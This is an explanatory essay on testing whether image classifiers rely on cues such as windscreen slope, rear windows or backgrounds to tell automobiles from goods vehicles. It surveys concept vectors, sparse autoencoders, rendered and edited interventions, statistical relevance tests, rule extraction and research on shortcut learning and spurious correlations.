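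In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied this problem in networks trained to recognise named properties. One network identified properties of birds, including the colour, length and shape of the bill. When they erased the bill from a picture, the network still predicted bill properties with high confidence. For two of the properties, it did so even when they erased the whole head. The network had evidently learned to infer bill properties from other parts of the bird.

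For a more controlled test, the researchers generated pictures of simple solid shapes. In one training set, a ring and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) were always either both present or both absent. The researchers then tested the trained network on pictures in which the shapes appeared independently. It recognised the ring with 99.5 per cent accuracy, but the icosphere with only 43.1 per cent. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall once the correlation between the shapes reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at weaker correlations. When cubes and spheres always appeared together in training, the network recognised both badly.

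An ordinary test set did not reveal the problem, because it had the same correlation as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues suggest splitting the test pictures into one group with both properties or neither and a second group with only one. If the network recognises a property much less accurately in the second group, it is probably using the other property as a substitute. Someone with a concept vector for inclined windscreens could use this split to check whether the vector still detects them on vans without rear windows, and whether it falsely detects them on cars with upright windscreens and rear windows.

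Such checks can be inconclusive. Heidemann and colleagues could apply the split to only 18 of 903 pairs of properties in a collection of German traffic signs, because the other pairs had too few suitable pictures. For one pair, the digits 1 and 2, the split suggested that the network had learned 1 better than 2. But erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. The researchers suspect that other correlated features were involved.

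### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a concept vector to test only for properties that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds recurring patterns in the activations without being told what to look for. Most early work was on language models, but researchers have begun to apply the method to images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies it to a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy.

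The classifier's last stage before the final scores divides each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with 768 activations. Sharma's autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features, most of which should be zero or close to it for any one patch, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from the features:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of 768 activations, z is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

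loss = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + 0.01 × mean size of z

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each patch with only a few features. In Sharma's experiment, the reconstruction preserved 99.8 per cent of the variation in the activations.

For each of the strongest features, Sharma then looked at the 50 patches that activated it most. One feature mainly responded to the passenger windows of airliners, another to the windows of business jets and a third to the cockpits of old warplanes. These labels are approximate. The cockpit feature sometimes responded to other parts of the nose, and 90 per cent of the top patches for the business-jet feature came from one family, the Gulfstream, so that feature might partly represent the family.

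To test whether the features mattered, Sharma chose eight of them and, for the pictures that activated them most, either blurred the relevant part of the picture or set the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
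| Blur the feature's patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero in all patches | 0.10 | 0% |

The features marked parts of the picture that mattered to the classification, but removing a single feature never changed the answer. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over several features, so that the others can make up for the loss of one. Blurring a wider area around the cockpit feature changed 38 per cent of the answers, compared with 10 per cent for a random area of the same size. However, the wider blur covers up to nine of the 49 patches, almost a fifth of the picture, so it removes much more than the feature.

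Sharma studied one classifier and one autoencoder and chose the eight features by hand, so other networks may well behave differently. Sharma cites Stevens and colleagues (2025), who argued that researchers should test visual features with interventions and not rely only on the pictures that activate them most.

If the 50 patches that most strongly activated a feature in a vehicle classifier all contained inclined windscreens, that would suggest the feature responds to them. But a patch one-seventh as wide as the picture could easily include part of the roof and bonnet, and the feature might be responding to those instead. The top patches also would not show how the feature responds to moderate slopes.

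### Information that is present but unused

A network can contain information about a property without using it to produce an answer, as Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks did. For example, a final layer might have two units, one that measures windscreen slope and one that responds to rear windows, with an automobile score equal to 0 times the first activation plus 3 times the second. A linear classifier could read the slope accurately from the first unit, but changing that unit would not affect the score.

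In this case the sensitivity should be zero, and it is if the concept vector for slope is (1, 0). But if most of the example pictures with inclined windscreens also show rear windows, the vector might be (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity would then be 0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, and someone looking only at this result would wrongly conclude that the network uses the slope.

Rajaram and colleagues measured more directly how the features present in a network differ from those it uses. They made composite pictures of two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, and trained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such combinations. They then blocked selected groups of units and measured how much accuracy fell. Blocking random units, or units with the largest weights, had almost no effect. Blocking the units that an object activated most strongly reduced accuracy substantially, but blocking the units that their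 own method selected reduced it much more. The last two groups had few units in common, so some units respond strongly to an object but contribute little to the answer.

Olah and colleagues found the car circuit in *Zoom In* by looking at weights. Despite the result for large weights, the weights were probably a good guide in that case, because the automated method selected the same units in the original network.

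Rajaram and colleagues blocked the units for sports cars, then showed the network a sports car with a loafer. The network gave roughly equal probabilities to all the combinations that included a loafer. Blocking the units had removed the information about the car but not about the shoe, which is good evidence that the network had been using those units to recognise sports cars.

They also tested CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, on pictures of traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written across them. It identified the light's colour correctly in only 3 per cent of these pictures. Blocking a group of units that responded to text raised this to 87 per cent. The block affected 6 per cent of the connections in one layer.

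A similar experiment on a vehicle classifier could show that a group of units affects the automobile score. The claim that those units represent the windscreen's slope would still rest on interpretation, so there is good reason to change the slope in the picture as well.

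## Testing whether the windscreen changes the answer

Heat maps and concept vectors can suggest that a classifier responds to the windscreen. A stronger test is to intervene by changing the windscreen's slope while keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the score changes.

### One vehicle with many windscreens

It is hard to change the windscreen of a real van, but easy to change that of a 3D model, which a program called a renderer can turn into a picture. The procedure could go as follows:

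1. Choose several base vehicles from each class and check that the network classifies ordinary renders of them correctly.
2. Give each vehicle windscreens from 25 to 85 degrees in steps of 5, which makes 13 slopes.
3. Make every version with and without rear side windows, and with and without an open load bed. This gives 52 versions of each vehicle.
4. Render them all with the same camera position, paint, lighting and background.
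5. Record the scores for "automobile" and "goods vehicle" and plot the difference against the slope.
6. Repeat from other camera positions.

The design includes the load bed because it is a visible defining condition, at least under the American regulations, whereas rear windows are only a cue. The design can't include payload because changing it would not change the picture.

However, the slope can't change by itself. Making a 90 cm high windscreen more upright, from 32 to 48 degrees, frees 63 cm of length that has to go to the bonnet or the roof. One solution is to make two series, one that lengthens the bonnet and one that lengthens the roof. If the score changes the same way in both, the length of the bonnet or roof is probably not the reason.

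Aerodynamics researchers have already built adjustable car models. *DrivAerNet* (Elrefaie, Dai and Ahmed, 2024) starts from a reference car that combines the BMW 3 Series and the Audi A4, and varies 50 measurements, including some of the windscreen, to produce 4,000 cars. Its successor, *DrivAerNet++* (2024), lists windscreen inclination as a parameter, so in principle the models can do what the test requires. But the angle ranges only from 1.8 below the starting value to 2.5 above it, apparently in degrees. In the invented two-class fleet, the full 4.3 degrees would change the log-odds by about 1.1, which is measurable but far too little to trace a full curve. All the models are also passenger cars (fastbacks, estates and notchbacks).

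An older set of vehicle models in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Aerodynamic Evaluations of Arbitrary Vehicle Shapes* (2021) has similar limits because its creators excluded shapes that would be ugly or hard to manufacture. Someone testing a vehicle classifier would therefore have to model their own vans and a wider range of windscreens.

### Reading the curves

The table shows the probability that each of three invented classifiers would assign to "automobile". The first applies a strict rule with a cutoff at 40 degrees. The second weighs the slope and the rear windows, using the numbers from the earlier example. The third uses only the rear windows.

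| Slope | Strict rule, with or without windows | Both cues, windows present | Both cues, no windows | Windows only, present | Windows only, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 degrees | 100% | 99.5% | 73% | 83% | 6% |
| 35 degrees | 100% | 94% | 18% | 83% | 6% |
| 45 degrees | 0% | 58% | 2% | 83% | 6% |
| 55 degrees | 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 83% | 6% |

If a classifier applies a rule about windscreen slope, its output jumps at a fixed angle, whatever the vehicle's other features. If it has learned a tendency instead, its output changes gradually with the slope, and other cues can outweigh the slope. In the second classifier, the answer changes at 28.9 degrees for a vehicle without rear windows and at 46.2 degrees for one with them, so rear windows raise the angle by about 17 degrees. If a classifier ignores the slope, its output stays constant as the slope varies, although other features may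 affect how high that output is.

Adding a load bed gives a further check. If a network follows the American condition on open beds, the bed should change its answer from "automobile" to "goods vehicle" at every windscreen slope. If the answer changes only when the windscreen is fairly upright, the network is treating the bed as one more piece of evidence.

A steep tendency can look like a rule. If each degree changes the log-odds by 4 instead of 0.25, and the curve without other evidence crosses zero at 42 degrees, the probability of "automobile" falls from 98 per cent at 41 degrees to 2 per cent at 43. Rear windows still move the boundary, but only by about one degree, which a test in steps of 5 degrees would miss. An apparent jump is worth checking by rendering more slopes around it and adding the strongest competing cues available.

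A flat line can also mislead if it plots probabilities. Suppose other cues add 8 to a vehicle's log-odds. Moving its windscreen from 32 to 48 degrees lowers the total from 10 to 6, the same fall as for any other vehicle, but the probability falls only from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent. The procedure therefore records scores instead of probabilities.

### Experiments with rendered objects

The closest published experiment used vehicles but varied their position. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, including 20 vehicles such as school buses and fire engines. They rendered them on a plain background, because networks can sometimes identify an object from its surroundings. To check that the renders were realistic enough, they first showed a standard network, Inception-v3, 36 ordinary views of each object. It classified 83 per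 cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of real photographs.

In random positions, the median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent. Alcorn and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified positions for each object and changed one parameter at a time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards caused a misclassification in a median of 83 per cent of trials, and turning it to the side did so in a median of 69 per cent. The smallest rotation that changed a correct answer was typically about 8 degrees for tipping and 10 for turning. A school bus is still a school bus after such a rotation, so the network was relying on something that the definition of a school bus does not require.

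The experiment does not identify which feature mattered, because tipping a bus by 8 degrees tilts its windscreen and every other part of the bus by the same angle in the picture. Many of the starting positions were also unusual, so the result does not mean that a normal side view fails after a rotation of 8 degrees. It is still a good reason to fix the camera exactly, since a small accidental rotation could easily affect the network's answer more than the windscreen does.

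Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, tested a single feature more directly. They noticed that a network recognised a coffee mug less often when its inside was visible. Most mugs in the training photographs seemed to contain coffee, so perhaps the network was using the coffee as a cue. They rendered the same mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee from many viewpoints, and the network's answer stayed the same across all the mixtures at only 20.7 per cent of the viewpoints. With coffee, the most likely answer was "coffee mug". Adding water made "bucket" more likely, and adding milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely.

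Coffee is comparable to the sloping windscreen here, because mugs often contain coffee but don't need it to be mugs. The network recognised the mug model in only 13.4 per cent of renders on a plain white background, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change. Leclerc and colleagues report that one person went from the hypothesis to the result in less than a day.

The same experiments also showed a reason to vary features together. The network usually recognised an orange at double magnification, but failed at that magnification in front of one mountain scene. Testing magnification and background separately would have missed this failure. Similarly, the windscreen's slope might have no effect on how a classifier labels vehicles with rear windows, but a large effect on how it labels vehicles without them.

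To test whether such results apply outside the renderer, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room and photographed them, choosing five correctly classified and five misclassified scenes for each object. In 85 per cent of cases, the network classified both the render and the photograph correctly or misclassified both. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as hammers and drills. It may also be lower for vehicles, which are mostly shiny metal and glass, so at least a few of the important results should be checked against photographs of real vehicles.

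### Editing real photographs

Image-editing models can also change a single property of a photograph. They follow a written instruction, such as "make the fur darker", and a setting controls how strongly they apply it. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) increased this setting in steps and plotted the classifier's output at each step.

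The researchers tested the method on networks whose bias they knew. They trained one to tell cats from dogs using only dark cats and light dogs, another using only light cats and dark dogs, and a third using ordinary pictures. The first correctly classified 93.9 per cent of new pictures with the same colours, but only 45.8 per cent of pictures with the colours reversed. When the researchers gradually darkened the fur of a dog in a photograph, both biased networks changed their classification. The unbiased network still classified it as a dog, though its score for "cat" rose somewhat.

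A windscreen test might produce curves like these. Fur colour outweighed the animal's shape for the biased networks but was a weak cue for the unbiased one. Darkening the background had little effect on any of the networks.

Penzel and Denzler summarise each curve by its average steepness, ignoring whether it rises or falls. A value of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. For fur colour, the values were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. These are surprisingly close, given that only the biased networks changed their answers. The average also can't distinguish a rule from a tendency. If a curve only falls, its average steepness is roughly the total fall divided by the number of steps, whether the fall is sudden or gradual, so the full curve is much more useful.

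The researchers also test whether a curve could be due to chance. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, so the outputs no longer match the steps of the edit, and count how often the shuffled curve is as steep as the real one. All the fur and background effects passed this test, including a background effect with an average steepness of 0.00006. A statistically significant effect of the windscreen might likewise be too small to change any answers.

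Using many steps also helps because a network's output can rise and then fall as a feature changes. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier shown a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The estimated age might rise as the hair turns grey and then fall as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Many tests are useful because a network's reliance on a cue can change during training. In one of Penzel and Denzler's experiments, the effect of hair colour on a network's output fluctuated strongly from one pass through the training data to the next, although the network classified the original photograph correctly after every pass. A result for one version of a vehicle classifier may therefore not hold after the developers retrain it.

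### Edits that change too much

An editing model learns from pictures in which certain properties often occur together. If someone asks it to tilt a van's windscreen back, it might also lower the roof and add rear windows, since vehicles with sloping windscreens tend to have both features. A rise in the automobile score would then be weak evidence that the classifier responds to the slope. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) addresses a similar problem in methods that alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. These methods can unintentionally alter other features correlated with the label, so the paper adds a penalty for such changes.

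The opposite problem is that tiny adjustments to many pixels can make a network misclassify a picture that looks the same to a person. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls such a picture a false counterfactual, because it changes the decision but gives no information about the concepts that the model relies on. An editing model might make such adjustments by accident. One precaution is to have it make a change that should not matter, such as recolouring a distant wall, and check whether the vehicle's score changes.

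Penzel and Denzler report that some of their edits failed, but point out that people can at least look at the results. For windscreens, the person checking the classifier could measure the roof height, bonnet length and window area before and after each edit, and discard pictures in which these measurements changed too much. Rendering avoids most of this trouble because the 3D model specifies every surface.

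Even a perfect edit can produce a vehicle unlike anything in the training pictures, such as a heavy lorry with a windscreen at 25 degrees. The network's answer might then reflect the vehicle's strangeness more than any general reliance on slope. The curve is probably most informative at slopes found on both real cars and real goods vehicles. Photographs of real conflict cases, such as vans based on hatchbacks, can then show whether the network behaves as the curve predicts.

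### A statistical test on existing photographs

Some features are too hard to change without changing others. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. Altering it would also change the lesion's area, border and average colour, and there are infinitely many ways to do it. They propose a test that needs only ordinary pictures, the true labels, the network's outputs and a measurement of the feature in each picture.

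A simple correlation between the slope and the automobile score is not enough. Automobiles tend to have sloping windscreens and, if the network works at all, high automobile scores. The two would be correlated across the fleet even if the network looked only at the wheels. Reimers and colleagues therefore ask whether the feature and the output are still related among pictures with the same true label. In their notation, the feature X is relevant to the prediction P if

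X is not independent of P, given the true label

The windscreen test compares automobiles only with other automobiles, and goods vehicles only with other goods vehicles. The slope passes the test if, among automobiles, those with more inclined windscreens get higher automobile scores.

A test of the method used 10,000 small pictures of boxes and crosses. Seven patterns of six pixels occurred in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network was so simple that it could detect only one pattern, and its weights showed which one. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the network's output, but after the label was taken into account, only the pattern the network used was still significantly related to the output.

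The results on real photographs were less clear. One network distinguished two species of sparrow that birdwatchers tell apart by yellow marks near the eyes and a white throat. The test showed no significant effect of the size or colour of either mark. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the marks are not relevant to the classifier, but they had only 120 pictures, and it is easy to miss a real effect in a small sample. In a network that recognises 80 kinds of object, an object's vertical position mattered for 51 of them and its horizontal position for only 10. This makes sense because the developers had randomly flipped the training pictures from left to right.

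The test assumes that the label is the only common cause of the feature and the output. This assumption could easily be false for vehicles. The network in the earlier example ignores the slope and adds 3 to the automobile score for rear windows. If half of a fleet's vans with sloping glass have rear windows, but only a tenth of those with upright glass do, the windows add an average of 1.5 to the scores of the sloping vans and 0.3 to those of the upright ones. The slope would then count as relevant under the test, although changing it would not affect the score.

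Comparing only vans with the same windows would solve the problem in this case, but there may be other shared causes that nobody has measured. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can flag several redundant versions of one feature, that someone has to name the feature in advance, and that no single test of independence suits all data. The test takes little effort and uses real pictures, so it works well for choosing which features to render. If the two methods give different results for the windscreen, a careful intervention is better evidence.

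### Writing the result as rules

After these tests, it is tempting to summarise the classifier in a few if-then rules, and researchers have long tried to extract such rules from networks automatically. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, developed a method that can prove a rule correct for a given network. Suppose the proposed rule is "if the slope is between 25 and 40 degrees and there are rear windows, the answer is automobile". The method works roughly as follows:

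1. Give every unit in the network a range of possible activations. The ranges for the inputs come from the rule's conditions.
2. Assume that the rule is wrong, so that the output is in the range for "goods vehicle".
3. Narrow the ranges layer by layer, forwards and backwards, removing values that are incompatible with the others.
4. If no possible values remain, no vehicle that meets the conditions can get the answer "goods vehicle", so the rule is correct.

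In the classifier with two cues, the proof requires checking only the least favourable vehicle covered by the rule. That vehicle has a slope of 40 degrees, and its log-odds are still 1.56 in favour of "automobile".

Thrun tried the method on a network that predicted a robot arm's position from the angles of its five joints. Some positions were unsafe because the arm would hit the table. Under one extracted rule, the arm was safe if the second joint was at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3. That rule covered 17.1 per cent of all positions, and about 11 rules covered half. But 1,000 rules covered only 61.6 per cent, and 10,000 covered 84.4 per cent. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions was curved, and each rule described a box with straight sides, so filling the space near the boundary took more and more tiny boxes.

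The inputs in that experiment were joint angles, which a person can interpret directly. A vehicle classifier receives pixel values, so someone first has to measure properties such as slope and rear windows, then look for rules that connect those properties to the network's answers.

A common format for such rules is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. A tree trained on the network's answers instead of the true labels learns to imitate the network. The tree's fidelity is the percentage of pictures on which it gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a tree with perfect fidelity also copies all the network's mistakes.

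A tree can have high fidelity and still leave out a cue the network uses. An example is the classifier with two cues, applied to the invented fleet with equal numbers of each class, assuming that the cues are independent within each class. A tree that only tests whether the slope is below 40 degrees agrees with the classifier on about 84 per cent of vehicles, and a tree that only tests for rear windows agrees on 91 per cent. The second tree leaves out the windscreen, even though tilting the glass changes many of the classifier's answers. Its fidelity falls to 65 per cent on the rendered vehicles without load beds, which include each of the 13 slopes both with and without rear windows. Fidelity should therefore be measured on the rendered pictures as well as on ordinary traffic.

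*Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) describes another approach, which builds the tree from the network's internal activations. An input to a unit counts as significant if its contribution is at least a chosen share of the unit's total input and exceeds a small positive minimum. If three inputs contribute 2, 0.9 and 0.1 and the required share is 20 per cent, the third is dropped. Dropping small contributions makes the tree easier to read, but many of them can matter together. The positive minimum also excludes negative contributions, so an upright windscreen that counts against "automobile" would be left out.

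For the classifier with two cues, a perfect set of rules does exist:

- if there are rear windows, answer "automobile" below 46.2 degrees
- if there are no rear windows, answer "automobile" below 28.9 degrees
- otherwise, answer "goods vehicle"

These rules have a fidelity of 100 per cent and read like a definition, but they don't show that the classifier weighs evidence. It calls a vehicle with rear windows an "automobile" at both 25 and 45 degrees, but the log-odds fall from 5.3 to 0.3. If the classifier also used a third cue, such as a roof rack that took 0.5 off the log-odds, the rack would change the answer at 45 degrees but not at 25. Both thresholds would then be 2 degrees lower for vehicles with a rack.

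Each new yes-or-no cue can double the number of thresholds. Ten such cues could produce 1,024 thresholds, but the weighted sum behind them needs only 12 numbers: one weight for each cue, one for the slope and a constant. The weights are therefore a shorter and more informative description than the rules. In this classifier, each extra degree of slope lowers the log-odds of "automobile" by 0.25, and having rear windows raises them by 4.33.

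A deep network may have no short formula for the effect of the windscreen's slope, because that effect can depend on the other features. Thrun also doubted that compact and accurate rules would always exist, and wrote that neural networks "are their own best description". If there is no such formula, the most useful record is the measured curves, along with the vehicles, camera positions and range of slopes used to produce them.

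## When relying on a tendency is a fault

Tests with rendered vehicles can show that tilting the windscreen changes a classifier's answer, but whether this is a fault depends on what the classifier is for.

Two other features are easier to judge. Almost anyone would call it a mistake for a network to give higher automobile scores to vehicles on suburban streets, because the street is not part of the vehicle and a car in a quarry is still a car. But anyone applying the American fuel-economy regulations would want the network to give lower automobile scores to vehicles with an open load bed, because under those regulations a vehicle that carries property on an open bed is not a passenger automobile.

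The windscreen's slope falls somewhere between these cases. Like the load bed, it is part of the vehicle and has engineering causes connected with the vehicle's purpose, but it can change while the class stays the same, as the street can.

One practical worry is that a network will rely on the road behind a vehicle. Huttunen, Shokrollahi Yancheshmeh and Chen (2016), in *Car Type Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on pictures from the entrance gates of a Finnish port. They realised that it might recognise small cars by the background, because a large vehicle would hide it. They therefore used pictures from two gates with different backgrounds, and accuracy was 97.75 per cent, compared with 98.06 per cent for a single gate. The small difference suggests that the network did not rely on the background, but does not prove it, because a network trained on pictures from both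 gates could have learned both backgrounds.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a way of classifying that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A network that classifies its training pictures correctly but fails on new pictures of the same kind has overfitted. If it succeeds on both but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, it has learned a shortcut. The intended solution works on all three sets of pictures.

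The paper illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. The paper says that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

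By this definition, whether a classifier that relies on the windscreen has learned a shortcut depends on where its developers intended it to work. In the invented fleet with equal numbers of automobiles and goods vehicles, a cut at 40 degrees gives 84 per cent accuracy. At the courier firm whose vans are based on hatchbacks, the same cut gives only 53 per cent. The classifier has learned a shortcut if the developers intended it to work at both places, but arguably not if they meant it only for the first fleet.

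The definition combines the problem of a cue failing in new conditions with the problem of it differing from what the developers intended. These usually occur together but don't have to. If no one ever built vans with sloping windscreens or cars with upright ones, a network could rely on the slope and pass every test on real vehicles, but the slope still would not be what the M1 definition requires.

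### Several meanings of "spurious"

Researchers also call such correlations spurious. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and the correlation results from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both, so the tidal range helps predict how bright the night will be, although changing the tide would not change the light. They point out that such a correlation can be stable and useful.

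The slope of a vehicle's windscreen is also correlated with its legal class, because both depend on the manufacturer's decision to build a passenger car. But a saloon fitted with an upright windscreen would still be in M1, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, however few exceptions it has. The same is true of rear windows and low roofs.

This result depends on how the vehicles were labelled. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 judged each vehicle by its appearance. If a more upright windscreen would have led some of them to choose "truck", then the windscreen's slope was one of the causes of the label. The same cue can be spurious when the label comes from a registration record instead.

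Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Most relied on one or more of four working objections, and the table shows how these apply to the windscreen.

| Objection to a correlation | Papers | How it applies to windscreen slope |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | Applies if the task is to find the legal class, but not if it is to describe appearance |
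| It does not hold for new data | 126 | Applies at the courier firm, but not in a fleet like the training fleet |
| A person would not use it | 53 | Probably does not apply |
| It causes harm | 80 | Depends on what happens to misclassified vehicles |

In some cases all four objections apply. Bell and Wang describe a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. It learned this because both the token's position and the frequency of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, it can't be relied on at a new hospital, no doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong answer could harm a patient. The windscreen is harder to judge because only some of the objections apply.

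Each objection also needs more detail before anyone can apply it. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so researchers who want one that generalises have to specify where it should hold, and Bell and Wang found that few do. Relevance depends partly on the list of classes. In their example of a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, only the fish counts as relevant, because the dataset has a class for tench but none for anglers. Similarly, the slope of the windscreen would be clearly relevant if the classes were body styles such as "flat-fronted" and "bonneted".

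### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that nothing makes a classifier favor the features people would choose, such as an animal's tail or ears, over other patterns that predict equally well.

Their definitions make this precise. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when

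average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if its average correlation with the label stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every picture. It is non-robust if such changes can destroy or reverse that correlation. These changes are usually too small for a person to notice.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures very slightly so that an ordinary network put each one in a chosen class, then relabelled each picture with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture that plainly showed a ship might be labelled "automobile". The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

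Normal training gave 95.3 per cent accuracy. Training on the relabelled pictures gave 63.3 per cent when the new classes were random, far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In a harder version, every picture of one class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

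Other researchers dispute how far this explanation extends. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some alterations use no feature of the data and only exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so the two sides mostly disagree about how common each kind is. Researchers also disagree about how strange the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise that means nothing to people, while *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people recognise and others are artefacts of the dataset.

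Windscreen slope is a different kind of feature because anyone can see it, and no imperceptible change to a picture will turn a windscreen at 32 degrees into one at 48. But the general argument still applies. Slope does carry information about the class in many fleets, so a network that uses it has learned something about automobiles.

This doesn't make the reliance acceptable. Usefulness as defined above is an average over a particular collection of pictures, and the slope is much less useful at the courier firm. Ilyas and colleagues themselves conclude that developers who want robust and interpretable networks will have to build human preferences into training.

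### People also judge by appearance

One might reply that it seems unfair to call this a fault only in the network, because people do it too. Typicality experiments suggest that people judge many everyday categories by characteristic features, and someone who glances at a flat-fronted people carrier may well mistake it for a van.

However, people can often set appearance aside when they learn what a vehicle is for. Someone who hears that the supposed van was built to carry a family of seven will usually accept that it is a passenger car, much as the appeal judges in the Ford case discounted the rear seats. A classifier that receives only a picture cannot take in this information.

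This difference exists partly because the network has only a photograph, and a person with only that photograph could not check the vehicle's purpose either. But people also seem to depend less on context. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but lose much less accuracy than networks do when those surroundings are missing. That finding is about backgrounds, so it may not apply to parts of the object such as a windscreen.

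A network's mistake is still a mistake if people make it too. A toll attendant who charged drivers according to their windscreens would overcharge some of them, just as the network would. Bell and Wang add that most psychological research has used Western participants, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Developers may also want a system that does better than people, especially in medicine.

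### Backgrounds, wheels and building windows

Experiments can measure how much networks rely on things outside the object, but they can't determine which objection matters most. The main results here are from 2021 and 2022, and newer networks may behave differently.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 pictures in ten classes that match those of CIFAR-10. The car pictures show estate cars and convertibles, and the truck pictures show removal vans and articulated lorries. Paid workers outlined the object in every picture and marked 18 attributes, which included wheels, text and wings but not windscreens.

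The researchers took existing networks and trained a new final layer on each for the ten classes. All of the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate. The researchers then added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy again. They summarised the results as relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator makes scores comparable across networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. If accuracy is 80 per cent with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object, the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A negative score means the background matters more than the object.

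On average, noise on the object harmed classification more than noise on the background. The reverse was true for many pictures of ships, and heat maps suggested that the networks were relying on water and coasts. Surprisingly, ResNets trained on adversarially altered pictures depended more on the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ResNets did. This kind of training discourages the use of non-robust features, but evidently it does not ensure that a network relies on the object.

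Moayeri and colleagues also covered individual attributes with grey. For most combinations of network and attribute, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They conclude that attributes people find informative are not very important to the networks, although a simple classifier given only the list of attributes was 93.3 per cent accurate. Another possible explanation is that the evidence is spread over many features, as Sharma said of the aircraft classifier, so the rest of a lorry makes up for its missing wheels.

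RIVAL10 contains few borderline vehicles, because an estate car and an articulated lorry are easy to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict the results for a harder task. A network that has to separate cars from small vans might rely less on shortcuts because they no longer work, or more because it needs all the available evidence.

A network can also respond to something that looks like part of a car but is not. In *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a street scene contained a car, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. To look for weaknesses, they trained a second network that scores each small patch of a picture separately. They then searched for patches that showed no part of a car but scored highly as evidence for one. These included building windows, dustbins and kerbs.

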